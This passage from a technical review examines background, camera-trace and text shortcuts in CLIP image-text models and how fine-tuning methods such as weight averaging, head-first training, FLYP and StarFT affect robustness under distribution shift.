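| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet, labels | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 | 2.2 |

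The supervised ViT-B/16 loses half as many points as the same architecture trained on LAION-2B, but it starts from a higher accuracy, and more accurate networks generally lose fewer points. VGG-11, an older ImageNet classifier, loses slightly more than OpenAI's CLIP model, which is about as accurate on the easy photographs. A CLIP model trained on DFN-2B, a heavily filtered set of web images, matches the supervised ViT-B/16 on the easy photographs but loses 4.4 points more.

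The other published scores follow the same pattern. Excluding models with the ViT-B/32 design, which was used to help choose the photographs, CLIP models score about the same on the hard photographs as ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy on the easy ones, or up to about 5 points lower. So CLIP has no advantage here, whereas one CLIP model led by about 31 points on sketches. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, because the ImageNet classifiers were trained on different images, all labelled with the classes used in the test.

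### Choosing photographs by a model's mistakes

Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds in CounterAnimal, so the dataset was likely to be hard for CLIP models however robust they are in general. They reply that they wanted to find the shortcuts CLIP learns, which requires a CLIP model. They point out that accuracy also drops for CLIP models with other designs and training data, and they left ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M out of their analysis of model and dataset size. They also maintain that their procedure can reveal the shortcuts of any model it is applied to.

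This defence supports using CounterAnimal to test CLIP, because OpenAI's models, trained on a separate collection of web images, also have trouble with many of the same photographs. It gives little support to the claim that ImageNet classifiers are more robust. If the procedure finds the shortcuts of whatever model it starts with, then starting with an ImageNet classifier would probably have produced a test that made ImageNet classifiers look worse. Shi and colleagues found a similar reversal when they changed the reference test for effective robustness.

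The scores show signs of this selection. The ViT-B/32 used to choose the photographs lost 30.2 points on them. Other models with the same architecture lost 24.2 points when trained on LAION-2B, 23.5 when trained on OpenAI's data and 15.5 when trained on ImageNet labels. Some of the gap between the first model and the next two is probably due to chance, because the procedure picks the backgrounds on which the first model happened to do best and worst.

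Some of the animals may also have met the 5-point threshold for inclusion by chance. An average class has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs. At accuracies between 50 and 70 percent, the difference in accuracy between two backgrounds then has a standard error of nearly 6 points, which is larger than the threshold. The average drops are too large for chance to be the main explanation. However, the animals in the hard photographs may also be further away or in an unfamiliar pose, which could lower accuracy.

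### Errors that come from the background

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue that most of the errors on CounterAnimal have causes other than the background. They developed a method for finding which parts of an image a CLIP model uses. It groups similar patches of the image into clusters, blocks the network from using each cluster in turn, and measures how much the image's similarity to the text description falls. They count an error as background-driven if the clusters that matter most for the wrong answer lie mainly outside the animal.

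They applied the method to a ViT-B/16 that misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. Only 6.23 percent of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26 percent of those on the hard ones were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore occurred on 2.0 percent of the easy photographs and 3.4 percent of the hard ones, and this increase accounts for about a tenth of the drop in accuracy from easy to hard. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, in which the model relied on the animal itself.

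However, this method can miss a background shortcut. Suppose a polar bear's body adds 2.0 to the score for "polar bear" and 2.5 to the score for "brown bear", and snow adds 1.0 to the score for "polar bear". The model then correctly predicts "polar bear" on snow, by 3.0 to 2.5, but predicts "brown bear" on grass, by 2.5 to 2.0. Because the winning score on grass comes entirely from the bear's body, the method would record a confusion between similar animals, even though the model was right on snow only because of the snow. Agarwal and colleagues themselves give the example of a water ouzel, a river bird that CLIP recognises from the surrounding water.

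Their analysis therefore doesn't show that backgrounds explain only a tenth of the drop. Changing the background behind the same animal is a more direct test.

To build the COVAR benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives, and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. A CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these 33,000 images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Background-driven errors made up 15.6 percent of all errors, compared with 6.7 percent on CounterAnimal.

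They then altered the 33,000 images in other ways, for example by flipping them, changing the viewpoint or shrinking the object. Shrinking the object increased reliance on the background the most. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, it raised background-driven errors from 16.9 to 35.5 percent of all errors. A smaller object gives the model less to recognise and leaves more background in the picture. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking did, but hardly changed the share of background-driven errors.

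COVAR has its own weaknesses. The editing may have made the objects look less natural, which would lower accuracy on any background. An airship in a kitchen is also much stranger than a polar bear on grass. All 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues compared had learned from images and text, so the results can't show whether supervised networks would have done better.

In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested their own version of CLIP, without fine-tuning, on the Waterbirds dataset. The model recognised 80.2 percent of waterbirds on water but 48.1 percent of those on land. It recognised 71.7 percent of landbirds on land but 38.8 percent of those on water.

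A modified model used the same kind of contrastive loss, but its image encoder started from weights learned on images alone, its text encoder started from a pretrained language model, and it summarised an image by taking the strongest response to each feature anywhere in the picture. Changing the background lowered its score by only 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds. The experiment doesn't show which of the changes was responsible. But image-text training can evidently produce a model that relies heavily on backgrounds or one that hardly does, depending on details unrelated to the captions.

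### Larger models and larger datasets

On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models lost fewer points than smaller ones, but more training images did not consistently help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a much larger comparison. It tested 194 public image-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion samples.

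They measured worst-group accuracy on the CelebA portraits, where gender is the shortcut for predicting blond hair, and on UrbanCars, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). UrbanCars contains city and country cars and has two shortcuts, the background (city or country) and a nearby object (such as a traffic light or a cow). The combinations of car type, background and object make eight groups.

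The next table gives the rank correlations between the models' properties and their scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings of the models agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects but not at handling two misleading clues at once. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well models handled these clues. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 percent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent on UrbanCars.

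Large models tend to differ from small ones in more than size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in network size. On average, the larger network scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars result is weak evidence that size does harm, because worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons and fell in 13, and many of the comparisons involved the same models. Individual changes were also large. In the SigLIP 2 family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4 percent for the base model to 34.4 percent for the large model, then rose to 50.4 percent for the largest.

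Such swings may have little to do with shortcuts. A zero-shot classifier has no training step that sets the boundary between "city car" and "country car", so it may favour one answer. A model that recognised 95 percent of city cars and 50 percent of country cars, regardless of background or nearby object, would have a worst-group accuracy of 50 percent without relying on either shortcut. The wording of the descriptions can also move this boundary. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 templates, the correlation with the number of parameters rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

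A separate analysis provides better evidence about shortcuts. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between dataset size and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

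Both studies include some of the same models trained on LAION-2B, so their results can be compared directly. The table lists five of these models from smallest to largest.

| Network | CounterAnimal, drop in points | CounterAnimal, odds divided by | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 83.3% | 72.8% |
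| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 87.6% | 78.4% |

The largest model did best on all three tests, so the studies don't conflict as much as their conclusions suggest. The benefit of size on CounterAnimal also looks much smaller when measured in odds. The drop in accuracy, in percentage points, halves between the smallest and largest models, but an unusual background still cuts the odds of a correct answer by more than half. Wang and colleagues report that size also improves effective robustness, but most of the reduction in the drop seems to come from larger models being more accurate in general. The COVAR results are consistent with this, because background-driven errors barely changed with size. They made up 6.8 percent of all images for the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, 6.5 percent for the ViT-H/14 and 6.8 percent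 for the ViT-bigG/14.

The result for dataset size depends partly on very weak models. Models trained on 13 million samples from CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, averaged 3.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2 percent on the worst UrbanCars group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 40.7 percent with 128 million samples and 62.0 percent with a billion, but was 60.8 percent with 12.8 billion. More data may therefore help until a model recognises cars reliably, then do little to reduce its use of shortcuts. That would fit what Wang and colleagues found on CounterAnimal with models trained on hundreds of millions of images or more.

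Both studies attribute greater robustness to carefully filtered data. Sarridis and colleagues report that average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 78.7 percent for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, and 54.1 percent for models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered web images. They attribute the whole gap to filtering, but that claim is too strong because the averages cover different kinds of network. Filtering made no difference on UrbanCars when they compared models trained on a billion unfiltered CommonPool samples with models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset of similar size from the same source. Both groups averaged 62.0 percent. On CelebA, the DataComp-1B models averaged 81.1 percent and the CommonPool models 52.7 percent.

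The effect of filtering therefore depends on the shortcut, and filtering does not remove shortcuts in general. The ranking of datasets can even reverse between tests. On CounterAnimal, base and large models trained on OpenAI's data had smaller drops than those trained on LAION-2B. On UrbanCars, however, models trained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for those trained on LAION-2B.

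The study can't support or refute the claim that learning from text reduces reliance on shortcuts, because none of its 194 models was a purely supervised classifier. But the range of scores shows that models trained on images and text can do very well or very badly on the same pair of shortcuts.

### Traces of the camera

Photographs also carry traces of how people took and processed them, which are harder to see than backgrounds. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million LAION images that came with a record of the camera and its settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the settings varied with the topic. Photographs with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those about plots of land, and exposure times differed between photographs with captions about birds and those about kitchens.

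A caption about football seldom mentions the focal length. If an image-text model ignored whatever the text leaves out, as Palepu and Beam hoped, it would not learn these traces as a shortcut. To test this, Stojnić and colleagues drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each from the LAION subset. They measured the association between caption topic and camera settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

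The first set was a random sample, with a value of 0.255. For the second, they took each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity and kept only images from its 40 most common topics, which raised the value to 0.396. For the third, they reduced every topic within a combination to the size of the rarest topic, which lowered the value to 0.166. They then trained a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on each set with CLIP's loss.

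The test for reliance on camera type used photographs of the same subject taken with different types of camera, such as a smartphone and a digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its match among other images. The wrong images came from the same type of camera as the given photograph in one version of the test, and from a different type in the other. An encoder that did not rely on camera type would do equally well in both. The difference in performance between the two versions was consistently largest for the encoder trained on the set with the strongest association, and tended to be smallest for the one trained on the set with the weakest. The encoder from the weakest set was also the best at recognising what the pictures showed.

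The three sets differed in their mix of subjects as well as in the strength of the association, because limiting each combination of settings to 40 topics changes which subjects appear. This could affect how well an encoder recognises them. A second experiment, with ImageNet labels instead of captions, avoids this problem by keeping the pictures the same and changing only the correlation between compression setting and class. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 settings for JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and assigned one to each class. They then recompressed every training image, using the setting for its class with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise.

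As the correlation grew, the network's predictions depended more on the compression. When the correlation was high, its accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on images compressed in the same pattern as the training set. The network also encoded more information about other traces, such as resizing and camera make, even though only the compression was correlated with the classes. It seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

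Networks learned this kind of shortcut whether they were trained on captions or labels. The two experiments used different images and different traces, so they don't establish which form of training is worse. DINO and DINOv2, which learn from images without labels or text, were less sensitive to the traces. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that these models benefit less from a correlation between the camera and the subject, because their training doesn't require them to identify the subject.

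Randomly changing the colours of training images, blurring them and turning some grey greatly reduced a supervised network's sensitivity to camera and compression traces. Stojnić and colleagues also added a linear layer to already trained models, including CLIP, and trained it to hide the compression setting while changing the image vectors as little as possible. The layer also reduced sensitivity to other traces and often raised accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, with the largest gains in the most sensitive models. Altering images can therefore change how much a network relies on a shortcut without any text, and may have done so in Palepu and Beam's experiment.

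### Watermarks, written words and ambiguous names

Watermarks are the closest counterpart on the web to the letters on Palepu and Beam's X-rays. Images of cardboard boxes in LAION commonly carry a watermark, according to Li and colleagues' paper on UrbanCars, as cited by Stojnić and colleagues. A model trained on such data can learn to associate the watermark with the word "box" in the captions.

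Li and colleagues also found, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, that reducing reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on another. Stojnić and colleagues found instead that hiding compression traces also made models less sensitive to other traces. The two results are compatible if camera and compression traces share many fine details, so that hiding one kind of trace also hides others. A watermark and a background have less in common, so a network that stops using one can still rely on the other.

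Written words differ because they can appear in both the image and its caption. A photograph of a shop might show the word "bakery" on the sign and have the same word in its caption. The repeated word helps a model match the two, as the shared numbers did in Bleeker and colleagues' experiment, so training on such pairs encourages the model to rely on written words. When a later picture shows a different object with "bakery" written on it, the word can raise the model's score for the wrong class.

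In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such errors. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each CLIP image vector into a small number of components chosen from a list of 30,000. Many components respond to something recognisable, such as a colour or a style of drawing. They estimated how much a component contributes to the similarity between an image and a class name by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the similarity changes with that activation.

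For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much every component usually contributed for images in the class. They then looked for images outside the class that scored high and in which some component contributed far more than usual. After inspecting the results by hand, they had more than 220 cases of four kinds, caused by words with two meanings (such as "crane", a bird or a machine), names made of several words (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, or visual shortcuts.

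Ambiguous names cause errors but aren't shortcuts in the sense of an unstable correlation. If a user types "crane" and means the bird, a picture of a construction crane also matches the text. A supervised classifier doesn't have this problem because it learns its "crane" class from training images of the bird, not from the word.

Dreyer and colleagues then compared zero-shot classification, which uses text descriptions, with a linear classifier trained on the same CLIP image vectors. They measured how well each method separated real members of a class from the misleading images. The text descriptions were more robust to visual shortcuts, while the linear classifiers did better on ambiguous names and written words. Longer descriptions and templates such as "an image of" helped the text-based method, especially with written words, but helped less with ambiguous names. Larger CLIP models also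 did better.

This comparison used the same encoder in both cases, so it is relatively direct evidence that text can reduce reliance on shortcuts. But the choice of test images may have favoured the text descriptions. The visual shortcuts included 50 that earlier research had found in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on labelled ImageNet images is likely to learn those. CounterAnimal has the opposite bias, because its photographs were chosen based on the errors of a CLIP model using text descriptions. Each method does worse on the shortcuts in its own training data, so neither test can establish which is more robust in general.

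Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the image vectors of a CLIP model made for skin lesions. One of the components it relied on most responded to a red tint in the background, which the classifier treated as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 percent and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. The team then trained a new classifier on vectors from the same encoder, with random amounts of the red component added. The same tint now lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21.

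## How fine-tuning can undo the robustness of an image-text model

Dreyer and colleagues retrained only the head of their melanoma classifier, on data they had altered to break the shortcut. Developers often fine-tune the encoder too, on data without such corrections. A CLIP model fine-tuned on X-rays from one hospital might stop using a watermark it had learned on the web, start using the hospital's own marker, and get worse at reading X-rays from other scanners. The early research on fine-tuning CLIP measured only the last of these changes, as a loss of accuracy on shifted images.

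### Robustness that disappears during training

OpenAI's researchers had already noticed that CLIP lost most of its extra robustness when they trained a new classifier on its image vectors. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked models over the course of training and found that those pretrained on larger datasets showed effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. While they had this robustness, the models could correctly classify 10 percent of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

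Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured how much robustness a large CLIP model lost when fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last row of the table shows the results of their remedy, which averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
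| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Weights averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, but lowered it on the other four sets. This damage is hard to notice from the fine-tuning data alone. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted images.

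### How a new head distorts the encoder

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) attribute the loss of robustness to training an untrained head and a good encoder together. They illustrate the mechanism with a small linear network.

Suppose *x*₁ measures the signs of a disease in images from one kind of scanner, and *x*₂ measures them in images from another. The encoder computes a single feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, and the head multiplies it by *v*. The correct output is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Pretraining has set *b*₁ and *b*₂ to 1, so *v* = 2 would be right for both scanners. But the head is new, and *v* starts at a random value, 0.5. Every fine-tuning image comes from the first scanner, so *x*₂ is always 0.

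Each step changes an encoder weight by learning rate × error × *v* × that weight's input, and the head weight by learning rate × error × the feature. For an image with *x*₁ = 1, the output starts at 0.5 and the error at 1.5, so *v* and *b*₁ both grow. The weight *b*₂ stays at 1 because its input is always 0. If the steps are very small, *b*₁² − *v*² keeps its starting value of 0.75, and training ends when the product of *v* and *b*₁ reaches 2.

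| Training | *v* | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Output, first scanner | Output, second scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Head only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Head and encoder together | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1 | 2 | 1.29 |
| Head first, then both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After the encoder and head are trained together, their predictions are right on the first scanner but too low on the second, because the head has adapted to an encoder that changed only for the first. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It happens because the untrained head produces a large error, and training changes the encoder to reduce it. If the head already fits the data, the encoder stays almost unchanged.

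Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because the output for the second scanner rises from 0.50 to 1.29 and never gets closer to 2 than that. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test data vary in directions missing from the training data, the error on the test data stays above a fixed positive amount throughout fine-tuning.

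One study compared fine-tuning all layers with training only the head on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP and encoders pretrained on images alone. Fine-tuning all layers averaged 85.1 percent accuracy on ordinary test images and 59.3 percent on shifted ones, while training only the head averaged 82.9 and 66.2 percent. Training only the head was better on eight of the ten shifts, and the two exceptions were the test sets most like the training data. Fine-tuning all layers still did worse (61.3 against 67.1 percent) when the learning rate and stopping point were chosen by accuracy on the shifted images.

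Direct measurements support the theory less strongly. In one test on animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the representations of ordinary images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only by about a tenth, whereas the second scanner's feature in the example doesn't move at all. Such distortion may therefore explain only part of the lost accuracy.

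Training only the head isn't always safer. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods on images in several styles, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. On styles outside the training data, head-only training did worst, at 61 percent, and full fine-tuning did best, at 73 percent. The two results can both be right if the encoders differed in quality, since Kumar and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are poor.

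### Distortion can weaken a shortcut too

The same mechanism can weaken a shortcut. Let *x*₂ now be a letter printed on the X-ray, which the encoder learned during pretraining to treat as a sign of disease, and suppose the fine-tuning images have no letters. The letter counts as much as the real signs of disease if only the head is trained, but about two-thirds as much (1.29 against 2) if the encoder is trained along with a new head.

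This may have contributed to Palepu and Beam's result, since only their image-text encoder got a new head. Errors from the untrained head could have strengthened the encoder's response to the lungs more than its response to letters. Some of the image-text network's faster forgetting could then be a side effect of the new head, unrelated to the reports.

### Larger pretraining datasets and larger losses

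CLIP models owe much of their robustness to large and varied pretraining data. However, in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that under one common training set-up, the models with the most pretraining data kept the least robustness after fine-tuning. They used eight test sets related to ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and artificially corrupted photographs. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on it and measured how the model's accuracy changed on the other seven.

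The table gives their results for a ViT-B/16 with four kinds of pretraining. Every model had also trained on ImageNet before the experiment. The accuracies before and after are averages calculated from the published scores.

| Pretraining data | Number of images | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, labels | about 1 million | 42.7% | 44.0% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, labels | 14 million | 57.8% | 52.3% | −5.5 |
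| OpenAI's data, captions | 400 million | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B, captions | 2 billion | 61.5% | 23.4% | −38.1 |

The models with the most pretraining data started out as the most accurate and ended up far behind the others. Hwang and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **More to lose.** A more robust model has further to fall, but the ImageNet-21K model started only about 4 points below the LAION-2B model and lost far less.
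- **The contrastive loss.** CLIP models with a different patch size (ViT-B/32) lost 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after 2 billion. All three used the same loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference.
- **Overfitting.** The OpenAI and LAION-2B models learned the fine-tuning images more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, yet only they collapsed.
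- **Unusual images.** Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs instead of drawings or cartoons also caused a collapse. The LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 32.0 points, while the ImageNet model gained 1.5.
- **One damaged layer.** One layer in the middle of the network changed especially strongly. Freezing it made the LAION-2B model's average loss worse, at 50.1 points.

The untrained head in Kumar and colleagues' theory can't be the main cause here either, because these models already had heads trained on ImageNet.

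When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on a few ImageNet images per class, it lost accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images. Its accuracy recovered when they used more images per class. They conclude that CLIP models need enough fine-tuning data to stay robust, but they don't know why more pretraining data makes the problem worse.

The size of the collapse also depends on the fine-tuning settings. The main experiments used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, which is standard for ImageNet classifiers. Researchers usually fine-tune CLIP with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately, and a learning rate around 0.00001. With those settings, the LAION-2B model fitted the fine-tuning images just as well but lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. Hwang and colleagues point out that the OpenAI and LAION-2B models still lost the most. But the LAION-2B model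 would score about 57 percent on the shifted sets, well above the ImageNet model, which started at 42.7 percent and changed by less than 3 points. So more pretraining data leads to larger losses in both set-ups, but it leaves a model worse than one trained on ImageNet alone only with the SGD settings.

### Lost accuracy and lost features

Accuracy can fall even when the encoder has lost nothing. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a model fine-tuned on it may learn to give the other 800 low scores. According to Hwang and colleagues, Mai and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of the lost accuracy on absent classes comes from badly adjusted scores, which can be corrected without retraining the encoder. Absent classes can't explain the collapse after fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs, because those included all the classes.

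Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore measured the encoder separately. They trained a new linear head for some other task on the encoder from before fine-tuning, did the same with the encoder from after it, and took the difference in accuracy:

Δ = accuracy after − accuracy before.

They call a negative Δ "concept forgetting", meaning that even a head trained for the purpose can no longer recover as much from the encoder. They tested six ways of fine-tuning a CLIP model on ten tasks and found concept forgetting with all six methods. When they fine-tuned on satellite images, for instance, Δ was negative for nearly all the other tasks.

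Among existing methods, those that penalized the squared distance between the new and original encoder weights caused the least forgetting. Mukhoti and colleagues reduced forgetting further by penalizing changes in the features at several layers, with no loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Their method requires running the original encoder during training to compare features. They tested it on other tasks but not on shortcuts, and a penalty that preserves pretrained features would also preserve pretrained shortcuts.

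### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head with the encoder frozen, then fine-tune the whole network. In their experiments, this gave the best average accuracy on both ordinary images (85.7 percent) and shifted ones (68.9 percent). It also moved the encoder's representations about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. Training the head first is quick, so it adds little to the total training time.

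The method didn't fully preserve CLIP's zero-shot robustness. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a CLIP model fine-tuned this way scored 72.9 percent on ImageNet-R and 49.1 percent on ImageNet-A, compared with 77.6 and 50.1 percent for the zero-shot model. In Hwang and colleagues' harsher set-up, where the models already had trained heads, training the head first hardly helped, and the LAION-2B model still lost 37.1 points.

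All of these tests used general distribution shifts. If the fine-tuning data contain a shortcut, the head will learn to use it in the first stage, as the classifiers You and colleagues built on CLIP did. A well-fitted head then protects the encoder from distortion but provides no training signal to reduce the shortcut.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune a zero-shot model in the ordinary way, then average its weights from before and after:

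θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ stands for the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the large CLIP model averaged 76.9 percent on the five shifted sets, better than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. It was also slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points normally gives a network no better than chance. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned weights θ₁ were trained starting from the zero-shot weights θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The two models make different mistakes, and the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images, so its scores often outweigh the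 fine-tuned model's where the zero-shot predictions are better.

The method adds no computation to training or use, but it requires choosing α. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments with SGD, α = 0.5 still left the LAION-2B model with a loss of 21.6 points. The best mixture, 90 percent zero-shot and 10 percent fine-tuned, reduced the loss to 2.4 points. However, they chose it using the test results, and it uses little of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

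Wortsman and colleagues tested only general shifts, including satellite images from new places and wildlife photographs from new cameras. In a linear head, averaging with α = 0.5 gives a shortcut a weight of 2, whether fine-tuning raised that weight from 0 to 4 or lowered it from 4 to 0. The method should therefore help against shortcuts in the fine-tuning data but hinder the removal of those learned in pretraining.

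### Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss

Another approach is to fine-tune CLIP with the loss it was pretrained on. The best-known version is FLYP ("fine-tune like you pretrain"), which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2022. It turns each label into a short caption naming the class, and trains the image and text encoders together to match images with captions. This takes more computation than training the image encoder alone, but there is no untrained head to distort the features.

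In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared FLYP with other methods, including CaRot, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of a slowly updated copy of itself, and their own method, StarFT. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, then tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet and on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. None of the models trained on Waterbirds images.

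| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 87.1% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 85.6% | 27.1% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 87.2% | 21.5% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 63.7% | 89.5% | 27.1% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 90.1% | 40.2% |

FLYP was more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet and the shifted sets, but it scored 4.4 points lower on the worst Waterbirds group. A benchmark of sketches and unusual photographs would not have shown this drop. Kim and colleagues take the drop as evidence that fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches a model shortcuts. The evidence is fairly weak, because the drop was small and ordinary fine-tuning on the same images slightly raised the worst-group score. CLIP also relied heavily on backgrounds before any fine-tuning.

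Xue and colleagues' theory predicts that FLYP's captions will help little, because they only name the class. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, FLYP's contrastive loss did little to prevent the collapse. The LAION-2B CLIP model lost 36.6 points with FLYP and 37.4 with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Naming the shortcut in words

An image-text model lets a developer describe a shortcut in words instead of labelling images for it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) describe the unwanted attribute in text and add a contrastive loss that separates it from the class it accompanies. The method improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, one of the benchmarks they tested. The developer must still find out first which attribute is misleading the model.

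StarFT uses a language model to guess likely shortcuts. Asked for features that might mislead an image classifier, GPT-3.5 suggested background, texture and resolution, then supplied phrases such as "in the mountains". Kim and colleagues attach these phrases to the class names to make extra captions. For each image, the original CLIP assigns probabilities *q̃* to the extra captions that name other classes, and the model being fine-tuned assigns probabilities *q*. The training loss is

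*L* = *L*꜀ + λ · (1/*N*) Σᵢ KL(*q̃*ᵢ ‖ *q*ᵢ),

where *L*꜀ is the contrastive loss on ordinary captions, *N* is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The penalty discourages the model from connecting images more strongly with backgrounds than CLIP already did.

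StarFT raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 25.9 to 40.2 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two classes. You et al. reached 89.7 percent by retraining the last layer of a CLIP vision transformer, but they used Waterbirds images balanced by bird and background, while StarFT used no Waterbirds images.

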